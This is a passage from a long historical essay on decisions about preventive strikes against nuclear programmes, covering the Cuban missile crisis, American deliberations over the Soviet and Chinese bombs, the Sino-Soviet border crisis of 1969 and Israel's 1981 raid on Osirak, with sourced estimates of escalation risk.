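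*Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional threats in nuclear crises, argues that a state needs a limited option that can succeed militarily without causing the level of escalation the state wants to avoid. The American air force could not offer Kennedy such an option, because the small strike might fail and the large one would probably not stay limited. McNamara asked what would happen after the first hundred sorties: "How do we stop at that point?"

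It was also unclear how long a strike would delay the Soviets. Robert Kennedy asked what would prevent them from rebuilding the sites six months later, and Taylor agreed that there was "nothing permanent about it". McNamara said that a blockade would have to follow any limited attack. Robert Kennedy pointed out that the navy would then have to sink Russian ships and submarines. A strike would therefore have required much of the same confrontation at sea as a blockade alone, and it would also have killed Soviets.

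On 21 October, General Walter Sweeney, whose Tactical Air Command would have carried out the strike, presented his plan to the president. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* records that about 100 sorties would suppress the air defences and cover the fighter bases, and about 250 more would attack the launchers, with six aircraft for each. Adding attacks on the fighters and bombers would raise the total to 500. Sweeney was certain that the strike would be "successful", but he did not expect it to destroy every known missile. Taylor told Kennedy that the best they could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of them.

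The officials assumed that there were about 48 missiles on the island, but they had located only about 30. Destroying 90 per cent of those 30 would have left 3 known missiles and 18 unlocated ones, or 21 of the 48. The day before, McNamara had said that a strike would destroy two-thirds at best. The CIA thought that between 8 and 12 missiles were already operational and that crews could hold them ready to fire at 2½ to 4 hours' notice. The final countdown took 20 to 40 minutes. The Cubans would have had 10 minutes' warning of the first wave of American aircraft and 40 minutes' warning of the second, so a crew that was ready for the countdown might have had time to fire before the second wave arrived.

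Accounts of the 90 per cent figure differ. CIA director John McCone wrote in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* that the air strike could not provide absolute assurance of destroying all the missiles, and that McNamara and Taylor "indicated a 90 per cent probability". A reader might take this to mean a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything. In the other notes of the meeting, Taylor offered to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles, which is a much weaker claim. If each of 30 missiles had an independent 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all 30 would be about 4 per cent. The U.S. State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21* supports the weaker version, since the air force chief also gave 90 per cent when Taylor asked about the chances of getting the known targets.

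Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara all told Kennedy that more strikes would have to follow the first on later days, and that these would lead "inevitably" to an invasion. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the Pentagon estimated that an invasion would cause 18,500 American casualties if nobody used nuclear weapons.

### Why Kennedy chose a blockade

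The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* records the main debate between the two plans, on 20 October. McNamara argued for a blockade to stop more missiles from reaching Cuba, followed by negotiations to remove those already there. He admitted that it would be slow, would cause political trouble at home and might make the United States look weak. But he argued that it would cause the least trouble with allies and would avoid both a surprise attack and a sudden military move that might provoke the Soviets into steps leading to general war. An intelligence estimate of the same day predicted that Soviet ships would not use force to get through a blockade.

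Taylor objected that a blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba. He said the Soviets would camouflage them, the chance to destroy them would be lost, and the United States would have to use force later with greater losses. McCone wanted to combine a blockade with an ultimatum. If the Soviets had not dismantled the missiles within 72 hours, American planes would attack them. McNamara thought an ultimatum was too risky. He said that an air strike would kill several thousand Russians, that the Soviets would probably make a "very major response", and that the United States could then lose control of events.

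Kennedy agreed that an air strike would bring a major Soviet response, perhaps a blockade of Berlin. He expected reprisals for an American blockade too, but thought the blockade would show within a day or two whether work on the missiles had stopped. He went ahead with it and ordered preparations for an air strike in case it failed. The next day, Robert Kennedy opposed a surprise strike as "a Pearl Harbor type of attack" that could provoke unpredictable Soviet responses and even a general nuclear war.

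The blockade was still a use of force. Bundy had noted on the first evening that the navy would have to shoot if a captain refused to stop. Kennedy's advisers tried to keep this risk small. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, preferred to call it a "quarantine", and Kennedy at first left oil off the list of banned cargoes after Rusk argued that including it would blur the difference between removing the missiles and overthrowing Fidel Castro's government.

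In Schelling's terms, Kennedy had moved towards the edge and left Khrushchev to decide whether to follow. The National Security Archive's Soviet documents show that, as predicted, ships carrying missile troops and equipment turned back rather than challenge the blockade. But Taylor was also right that the blockade would not stop the work in Cuba. The commander of the Soviet missile division later reported that on 27 October his men could have fired from all 24 launchers. It took a bargain to remove the missiles.

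### The missiles in Turkey

The United States had already put medium-range missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet Union. On the first evening of the crisis, Kennedy seemed to have forgotten this. Puzzled by Khrushchev's motives, he compared the Soviet deployment in Cuba to the United States suddenly starting to put a large number of such missiles in Turkey, which he thought would be very dangerous. Someone whom the transcribers tentatively identify as Bundy told him that the United States had done so.

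Officials soon saw that they might be able to trade these missiles. On 18 October, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, wrote notes on a possible exchange of the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey and Italy. The National Security Archive credits him with anticipating the kind of settlement eventually reached. At the meeting on 20 October, McNamara said the United States could get the missiles out of Cuba only if it offered something in return. Kennedy agreed that at some point he would have to offer to withdraw the missiles from Turkey and Italy, if the Russians raised the matter. He sharply rejected a proposal by Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, to give up the American base at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba as well, because it would suggest that the United States had left out of fear.

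On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade the island, and his brother had privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within months. Keeping the second promise secret made the deal easier for Kennedy to accept, because he cared less about keeping those missiles than about looking weak to allies and voters.

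Fearon's theory predicts that such a bargain should exist, since both sides preferred it to war. It was also easier to reach than a deal to end a weapons programme would be, because Khrushchev was giving up a place to put missiles but keeping the ability to build them. American planes could photograph the sites as crews took them apart, although Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, had warned that the United States would need continuing inspections to be sure nobody made the missiles ready again.

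### What the Americans did not know

McNamara told the meeting on 20 October that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba, but there were almost 43,000. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) adds that some of these troops were within fifteen miles of Guantanamo with nuclear cruise missiles that could have destroyed the base in minutes. Taylor had warned on 16 October that an attack on Cuba would probably bring fire on Guantanamo, but he was thinking of artillery and mortars.

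The Soviet force in Cuba had 98 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for use in battle, which did not leave the island until 1 December. According to the National Security Archive, 80 were for cruise missiles, 12 were for short-range Luna rockets and 6 were aircraft bombs. American intelligence did not detect any nuclear warheads in Cuba during the crisis, either for these weapons or for the larger missiles. Planners assumed the larger missiles had warheads but discounted the possibility of tactical ones, even after photographs showed the Luna rockets on 25 October. They also mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences.

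American officials learned in January 1992 that the tactical weapons had been in Cuba, when the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov revealed it at a conference in Havana. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that McNamara and other American experts said they had not known about them, although some intelligence reports during the crisis had mentioned such weapons.

Whether Soviet officers would have used the tactical nuclear weapons is less certain. They had the physical means to do so, whereas the larger missiles needed codes from Moscow. In September 1962, the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order that would have let commanders in Cuba use the tactical weapons against an American attack if they could not contact Moscow. The defence minister never signed it, but Gribkov said that the minister had given the commanders the same authority orally before they left for Cuba. On 27 October, Moscow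 sent a strict order not to use the weapons without its permission.

The National Security Archive infers from that last order that commanders had expected to use their nuclear weapons, and concludes that they would very likely have fired them in their first salvo against an American landing. The order suggests that Moscow was worried about this. But it also made nuclear use less likely from the day it arrived, provided the officers obeyed it under bombardment and could still communicate with Moscow. The danger was probably greatest earlier in the week, when Sweeney's aircraft might have attacked and Moscow had not yet issued such a strict ban.

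The tactical weapons matter to estimates of *r* because an air strike was likely to lead to an invasion. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a strike had an 80 per cent chance of leading to an invasion, and that any use of nuclear weapons in Cuba had a 30 per cent chance of growing into a general war. A planner who put the chance of Soviet troops using nuclear weapons against a landing at only 5 per cent would estimate the escalation risk at 1.2 per cent. With the figures used in the test above, the strike would pass by 14 to 4.2. If the planner was wrong about the weapons on the island and the chance of nuclear use was really 50 per cent, the escalation risk would be 12 per cent, ten times the estimate, and the strike would fail by 14 to 15.

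The blockade also carried a hidden risk. The US Navy tried to make Soviet submarines surface and did not know that they carried nuclear weapons (torpedoes, according to the National Security Archive). The Moscow Times (2012) reports that the submarine crews came close to using them. The historian Michael Dobbs told the newspaper he was struck by how much Kennedy "didn't really know and didn't fully control". Kennedy chose the blockade partly because it seemed less likely to get out of hand, and it probably was, but he underestimated the risks of both plans.

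McNamara was cautious even though he was as wrong as everyone else about the troops. On the first evening, he was already saying that the government had not thought through the consequences of an attack. On 20 October, Taylor said he did not share McNamara's fear that American use of nuclear weapons in Cuba would bring a nuclear reply.

Some of the danger remained after the settlement because Kennedy's deal with Khrushchev did not cover the tactical warheads in Cuba, which Kennedy did not know existed. In November, Khrushchev's envoy to Cuba, Anastas Mikoyan, proposed giving the Cubans the remaining weapons once they had learned to operate them. He changed his mind as it became clear that Moscow could not control Castro, who had ordered his air defences to shoot at low-flying American planes. Castro pleaded to keep the warheads and suggested hiding them in caves. The warheads eventually left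 on an ordinary cargo ship, and American intelligence did not know what it was carrying.

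## The Soviet and Chinese bombs: attacks considered and rejected, 1945–1969

In Cuba, Kennedy faced missiles that the Soviet Union already had and had moved there. U.S. officials also had to decide whether to use force to keep first the Soviet Union and then China from becoming nuclear powers at all. In 1969, Soviet leaders faced a similar choice over China, which by then had a handful of nuclear weapons. The stronger state held back each time, though not always for the same reasons.

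### A lead that could not last

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials knew this would not last. Advocates of preventive war argued that the United States could defeat the Soviet Union now, but that in a few years the Soviets would be able to destroy American cities. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a realistic United States would not let any country except its firm allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's means of making them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war unless the Soviets accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured an early attack.

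It is hard to say how many officials favoured preventive war. The historian Gentile finds that the idea became widespread after the Second World War, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. Marc Trachtenberg's essay *A "Wasting Asset"* also finds that such thinking was common in the government until about 1954. But cryptic remarks are easy to over-read. A general who spoke of acting before it was too late may have been calling for preventive war or only for more bombers.

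The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Earlier that summer, the CIA had estimated that the most probable date was mid-1953. An attack could no longer keep the Soviets from getting the bomb, but it might still defeat them before they could do the United States much harm. In June 1950 the Americans had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviets could hit American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or by smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships.

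Two American officials publicly argued for preventive war in the summer of 1950. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned his remarks. General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to, and the air force suspended him. On 1 September President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

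### Why atomic bombing would not have been enough

Anderson's boast depended on his crews knowing where the Soviet atomic sites were. American planners had few recent photographs of the Soviet interior, and the U-2 spy plane did not fly over it until 1956.

The American arsenal was also weak, despite the nuclear monopoly. In mid-1947 it consisted of 13 bombs, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a committee of officers reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the Chiefs wrote that assumption into their emergency war plan. The bombing would have badly damaged Soviet industry, but the Soviet army could still have marched into Western Europe. America's allies would therefore have suffered much of the harm from an American attack.

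These limits weighed heavily in NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that argued for American rearmament. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the team that drafted it between February and April, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*. He thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than the previous autumn. The paper predicted that the Soviets would have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do the United States very serious damage in a surprise attack.

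Nitze's team nonetheless rejected preventive war. They did not expect an atomic attack to make the Soviet government surrender, and thought its forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The United States would then have to fight a long war in which Western Europe might be ruined. They also thought a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and "morally corrosive". They expected doubts that the war was just, especially in Western Europe, to make it harder to build a stable order after victory.

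Instead of attacking, the United States tolerated the Soviet bomb and spent far more on defence. Trachtenberg argues that timing was part of the reason. The United States was weaker in 1950 than it expected to be after two or three years of rearmament, so even officials who wanted a showdown had reason to put it off.

By 1954 the United States had well over a thousand bombs, but the Soviets had tested a thermonuclear device. That spring a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected that this was contrary to American principles. President Eisenhower worried about the cost of permanent readiness, but he turned the idea down, and his government's security policy at the end of 1954 explicitly rejected preventive war.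 He doubted that victory would be worth having. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a starving region stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government or communications.

Of the five questions, the one about how much harm an attack would cause mattered most in this case. American officials thought tolerating a Soviet bomb would be very dangerous, and NSC-68 said so at length. But a limited strike was not an option, because they could not find all the Soviet plants or stop the Soviet army from retaliating in Europe. Any attack would have meant a larger war from the start, so there was no separate risk of escalation to estimate. Even that war might not have delayed the Soviet programme for long. A defeated Soviet Union could have started building bombs again unless American troops occupied the country, and Eisenhower did not see how anyone could govern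 what remained of it.

### Kennedy looks for a partner

China was a far weaker opponent than the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and its programme depended on a few large plants. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified papers to show how seriously the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking those plants.

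Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale bomb programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. Kennedy was more alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb than many of his officials were. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963, McGeorge Bundy told the CIA director that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable", and that the United States should be prepared to act if China did not stop.

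In September 1961 the State Department's chief planner, George McGhee, suggested encouraging India to test a bomb before China did, perhaps with American help, so that China's would make less of an impression in Asia. Rusk, the secretary of state, refused, saying that helping the bomb to spread would start the United States down "a jungle path from which I see no exit".

In February 1963 Nitze, who had moved to the Pentagon, asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States might press or coerce China into signing a nuclear test ban. Their list included propaganda, sabotage by Taiwanese agents, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air attacks on the nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But in his covering memo General Curtis LeMay called overt force "unrealistic", because China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it. The Chiefs also thought that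 an American attack without Soviet support would probably bring retaliation and escalation, but that China might give in quickly if the Soviets cooperated.

Kennedy hoped for such cooperation because the Soviet Union and China had been quarrelling for years. In July 1963 he sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a limited test ban and instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev would be willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent China's nuclear development. Kennedy had even raised the possibility of giving up a planned NATO missile force, which the Soviets disliked because it would give West Germany a say in nuclear decisions. Rusk had objected.

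Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that a nuclear China would become "more restrained", because countries without such weapons shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson think he also refused because discussing an attack on another communist country would have damaged him politically.

Historians disagree about whether Kennedy intended military action. Bundy later described the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". His account of the planning conflicts with the papers, which show that the Pentagon asked the Chiefs for a plan of attack less than a week after Harriman's talks ended. Kennedy's intent is harder to establish, because governments often prepare for attacks they never order and he died before the Chiefs had finished the plan.

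### A raid on the wrong factory

The Chiefs completed their plan for a conventional air attack in December 1963. It needed so many sorties that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington and proposed a commando raid for which the United States would supply transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach the plant at Baotou without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the failed 1961 landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba. The CIA and Chiang agreed to set up a joint group to study the idea.

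Baotou was the wrong target, because China was enriching the uranium for its first bomb at Lanzhou. American analysts assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook the Baotou plant for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it resembled a French one. It actually made nuclear fuel components and a uranium compound used in enrichment. In 1963 American officials thought that the Lanzhou plant had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 enrichment stages it would need, and the following year a State Department study suggested that it might never be finished. But Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory weapons material by mid-January 1964. A successful raid on Baotou after that might have delayed later bombs but would probably not have stopped the first test.

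The CIA misjudged the date of China's first nuclear test because it assumed the bomb would use plutonium. In August 1964, satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in western China, and the CIA concluded that a test site there could be ready within two months. It still did not expect a test before 1965, because it thought China would not have enough plutonium. On 15 October, CIA scientists wrote that a test could come at any time and would probably come within six to eight months. China tested a uranium bomb the next day.

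The Americans were right that China was building a bomb, but their mistakes made it impossible to know how long an attack would delay it.

### Robert Johnson's lower estimate

While Kennedy was looking for ways to stop the Chinese bomb, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, studied how much harm it would do. He concluded in October 1963 that it would not alter "the real relations of power among the major states" or the military balance in Asia. He judged that because China was open to American attack but could not strike the United States, its leaders would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. They mainly wanted the bomb to deter such an attack, and Johnson granted that it had "direct military value" for this purpose, as the National Security Archive notes.

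The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes Johnson's view that even intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the United States and China. He expected America's military problems to stay much the same, such as small border wars and Chinese support for revolutionaries. He worried more about the political effects, because neighbouring countries might start to defer to China or build their own bombs. He recommended reassuring them and keeping enough conventional forces in Asia to respond to Chinese probes without relying on nuclear weapons.

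In April 1964, Johnson completed a second study, of the possible attacks. He thought destroying the plants would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt them underground with better air defences. The Americans might not have found every plant, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. A covert raid was the most politically feasible option, but a team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could only damage a plant, and attacks on several plants would have to happen almost simultaneously. The one large benefit he saw in an attack was that India, and possibly Japan, would lose an immediate reason to build a bomb.

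Some officials thought Johnson had understated the danger. Bundy and a colleague complained that a summary of Johnson's views "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that the United States would suffer far more from losing two or three of its largest cities than China would from a similar loss. This objection to Johnson's asymmetry is reasonable, because a small Chinese force might one day be able to do that much damage.

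On 15 September 1964, Bundy, Rusk, McNamara and McCone agreed that it would be better to let China test a bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". President Lyndon Johnson, who was campaigning on peace in an election seven weeks away, approved their advice the same day. The four advisers would consider attacking China's nuclear plants if the United States and China were already fighting, and they still wanted to ask the Soviets about joint action. Ten days later, Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, who seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted.

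### After the Chinese test

Robert Johnson's forecast of Chinese military caution was largely right. China announced on the day of the test that it would never use nuclear weapons first. It did not use the bomb as cover for attacking its neighbours, and it avoided open war with the United States during the Vietnam War. Burr and Richelson conclude that Johnson's forecast was far more accurate than Kennedy's fears, and that an attack would have done much more harm than good. The claim about an attack is harder to support, because nobody can observe what it would have led to.

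The political effects were more mixed. Most countries reacted calmly, but Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, was appalled and demanded an attack on the plants before China could deliver its weapons. American intelligence soon reported that the leaders of India and Japan were considering building their own bombs. Japan never built one, but India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Johnson had foreseen this danger and thought American reassurance could contain it. An attack in 1964 might have postponed the Indian programme, or it might have convinced India's leaders that a country without the bomb was not safe.

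The United States tolerated the Chinese bomb but tightened controls on trade that might help the programme, and officials used the prospect of Chinese long-range missiles to justify work on missile defences. But the bomb also gave later presidents a reason to talk to China. Richard Nixon thought China's nuclear potential made a fresh approach necessary.

### The border war of 1969

China and the Soviet Union had long disputed parts of their border, including Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River. On 2 March 1969 about 300 Chinese soldiers who had dug in on the island overnight ambushed a Soviet border patrol. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao meant the attack as a warning that China would fight, because the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. Soviet leaders took the attack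 as evidence that China was becoming more aggressive. On 15 March the two sides fought again on the island, firing thousands of artillery rounds.

Gerson finds that China's nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on its decision to attack. This fits Robert Johnson's view that the bomb would not make China bolder, but it also shows that China could take large risks for other reasons.

The Soviet Union then combined offers of talks with threats. When Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Soviet radio broadcasts in Mandarin described what Soviet nuclear rockets could do. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites, and on 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the border of Xinjiang, in China's far west.

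Five days later Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department "point blank" over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman replied that he could not say exactly, but that the United States would be very concerned and would want to stay out. Harriman had raised much the same subject in Moscow six years earlier.

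### A plan or a threat

American officials disagreed about what the question meant. American intelligence analysts had already written in a *National Intelligence Estimate* of August 1969 that there was "some chance" Soviet leaders might think they could strike the Chinese sites without starting a long war. They added that the Soviets had reasons to attack soon, before the Chinese nuclear threat grew. William Rogers, the secretary of state, thought Davydov was too junior to know of any such plan and put the chance of a strike at well under half. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took the question more seriously and did not think the Soviets would ask it lightly. In late August, American intelligence detected that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can be a sign of a coming attack. But Kissinger also suspected that Moscow wanted China to believe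 the United States was quietly going along.

Some of the evidence that Soviet leaders considered a real attack comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official who later defected. By his account, the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use very large nuclear weapons to "once and for all get rid of the Chinese threat". Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, replied that a massive attack would mean world war, and that a few bombs would not defeat such a large country. This is one man's recollection of an argument among generals, and it does not show that Soviet leaders were close to ordering an attack.

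Gerson finds no available evidence that Moscow seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, though it may have given more thought to a conventional one. He concludes that the threats were mainly meant to bring China to the negotiating table. The Soviets also asked several foreign communist parties how they would react to a strike, which makes more sense if they wanted Beijing to hear about it than if they were planning a surprise attack. The bomber exercises and the halt in flying are consistent with either a bluff or a planned attack, because a convincing bluff requires some of the same preparations.

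If the Soviet threat was a bluff, it worked, but it also raised the risk of a war that the Soviets probably did not want. On 27 August, Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters about the Soviet enquiries. China immediately ordered preparations for war, and on 11 September its premier, Zhou Enlai, met Kosygin at Beijing airport. Chinese leaders then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. Mao and other leaders left Beijing in October, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert.

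An actual strike would have been a poor bet for the Soviet Union. The CIA believed that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a few bombers, but Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying them all. State Department analysts pointed out that China might rebuild, so it was also uncertain how long a strike would delay its programme. The greatest danger was escalation on land. Mao had said privately in 1968 that China was, in a sense, "still a non-nuclear power", and in 1969 his government threatened to answer any attack with a long war fought by hundreds of millions of people. According to Shevchenko, the thought of millions of Chinese crossing the border terrified the Soviet leadership. This fear made tolerating China's bomb look worse, but also attacking it, since an attack was the most likely way to provoke an invasion.

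### Was force too costly, or the bomb tolerable?

The likely consequences of using force were severe enough to explain American restraint in the early Cold War. Officials who rejected preventive war still expected the Soviet bomb to put their country in great danger. The same explanation probably holds for the Soviet Union in 1969, if its leaders ever came close to attacking, since there is little sign that they had become less worried about China.

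In 1964 American officials had both reasons to hold back. An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose a strike would do the United States 10 units of harm and delay the Chinese bomb by four years, and a larger war would do 400 units of harm. If tolerating a Chinese bomb does 10 units of harm a year, as Kennedy might have thought, the strike averts 40 units and is worth making as long as the risk of escalation is below 7.5 per cent. If tolerating it does only 3 units of harm a year, closer to Robert Johnson's view, the strike averts 12 units and the limit falls to 0.5 per cent.

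The Chiefs' warning about retaliation and escalation suggests that acting alone was too risky even by Kennedy's standard. Soviet consent might have brought the risk below his threshold of 7.5 per cent, but hardly below the 0.5 per cent implied by Johnson's estimate. An official who fully accepted that estimate would therefore have had little reason to keep looking for a Soviet partner. The president's advisers kept looking, so the risk of acting alone probably restrained them more than any belief that the Chinese bomb was tolerable.

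Johnson's work still had some effect. Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy, wrote in November 1963 that if China was going to stay cautious, the United States had less incentive to attack. Rusk, who had liked the first study, sent the president a summary of Johnson's thinking the following spring. Bundy had been drawn to using force and thought such papers played down the danger, yet in September he too agreed to let the test go ahead.

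## Iraq was bombed, North Korea was not

Israel had fewer reasons to hold back in 1981 than the United States had in 1964. Its target was one unfinished reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran. In 1994 the United States planned a similar raid on North Korea but did not order it. In 2003 it invaded Iraq to remove weapons programmes that no longer existed.

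### The reactor at Osirak

Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear bomb long before he had a practical way to build one. In 1975, as Iraq's vice-president, he said publicly that buying French reactors was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Between 1978 and 1981 he repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*.

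Iraq had asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. France refused and instead sold Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor of a type much less suited to making plutonium. The French called it Osirak. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and it agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the reactor.

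Israel asked France to cancel the sale, and when that failed it leaked warnings to the press and turned to sabotage. In April 1979 Israeli agents blew up a warehouse in the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer, damaging the reactor core awaiting shipment there. They may also have killed several scientists and engineers who worked for Iraq. France delivered the reactor anyway. In September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq war, Iranian jets attacked the site but hit only secondary buildings, according to a CIA assessment cited by Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

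On 14 October 1980 the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, asked his security cabinet to consider an air strike. Several people there, including the deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence, questioned whether Iraq could build a weapon and whether a strike would work. Opponents also feared that even a successful strike would only postpone the problem, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. Begin overruled them. After the raid he told the public that without it "another Holocaust would have happened", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025). His policy of never letting an enemy of Israel develop weapons of mass destruction became known as the Begin doctrine.

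Begin also thought he had a deadline. His government said the reactor would start up in July or September 1981 (Jewish Virtual Library, *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility*). It said that bombing the reactor after that would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of people, so no Israeli government could have considered it. Kennedy's advisers had faced a similar deadline over Cuba.

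On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, but no Israelis. It was still risky, because the aircraft flew so close to their maximum range that they could not have fought off interceptors for long, according to the Washington Institute. The UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, and France, Britain and the United States criticised it. But Iraq was at war with Iran and no other Arab state responded with force, so Israel suffered "no real costs", in the words of The National Interest's *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*.

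### What the reactor could have produced

The case for the raid depended on how soon Osirak could supply the plutonium for a bomb. Even the most sophisticated small design, which Iraqi engineers might not have been able to build, needs about 5 kilograms. Reiter collected four estimates of the reactor's annual plutonium output, which imply very different times to produce that much.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
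|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

These figures describe what the reactor could produce if nobody interfered. Researchers at the US Congress thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection. The CIA calculated that Iraq could raise output to 10 kilograms a year by surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium. But it strongly believed that Iraq would have had difficulty building the blanket without the French or the IAEA noticing.

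Secrecy was the harder problem for Iraq. French technicians were to work at the reactor until 1989, and IAEA inspectors would have visited as often as every two weeks. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, operators would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used up fuel much faster than normal research, and France, the supplier, had promised to stop deliveries if it found evidence of misuse. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) concludes from declassified American documents that the Europeans building the reactor had already contained Iraq's ambitions.

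Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued at the time that inspections would fail. Iraq had kept inspectors out for several months after the Iranian raid, on the pretext that the building was unsafe, and it could have made plutonium between visits. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site during those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. This is a good answer for the years before 1989, but a weaker one for the years after the French staff were due to leave, when a cut-off of fuel would have been the main restraint.

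The raid also missed the material in Iraq that was closest to being usable in a bomb. In 1980 France had delivered about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent as reactor fuel. Some of it was still in Iraq, under IAEA seal, in 1990. Iraq then tried and failed to turn its enriched fuel into a weapon before the Gulf War began.

Begin was therefore right about what Saddam wanted and probably wrong about what the reactor could do for him. The Jerusalem Post's *IAF intelligence* describes an internal Israeli air force paper that acknowledges the intelligence before the strike was only partial. Osirak was not harmless, though. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who interviewed Iraqi scientists after 2003, reports that Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it ever got a better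 reactor that was not under inspection.

### Iraq starts again in secret

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. Before the raid, she writes, Iraq's pursuit of a bomb was "both directionless and disorganized". Saddam had jailed two of his senior nuclear scientists.

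One of them was the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar. Saddam freed him in September 1981 and told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel without "something to deter them with". Jafar later ran the programme. Reiter reports that it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* gives a higher figure of 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years. That figure comes from Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom other Iraqis and a former weapons inspector have accused of exaggerating.

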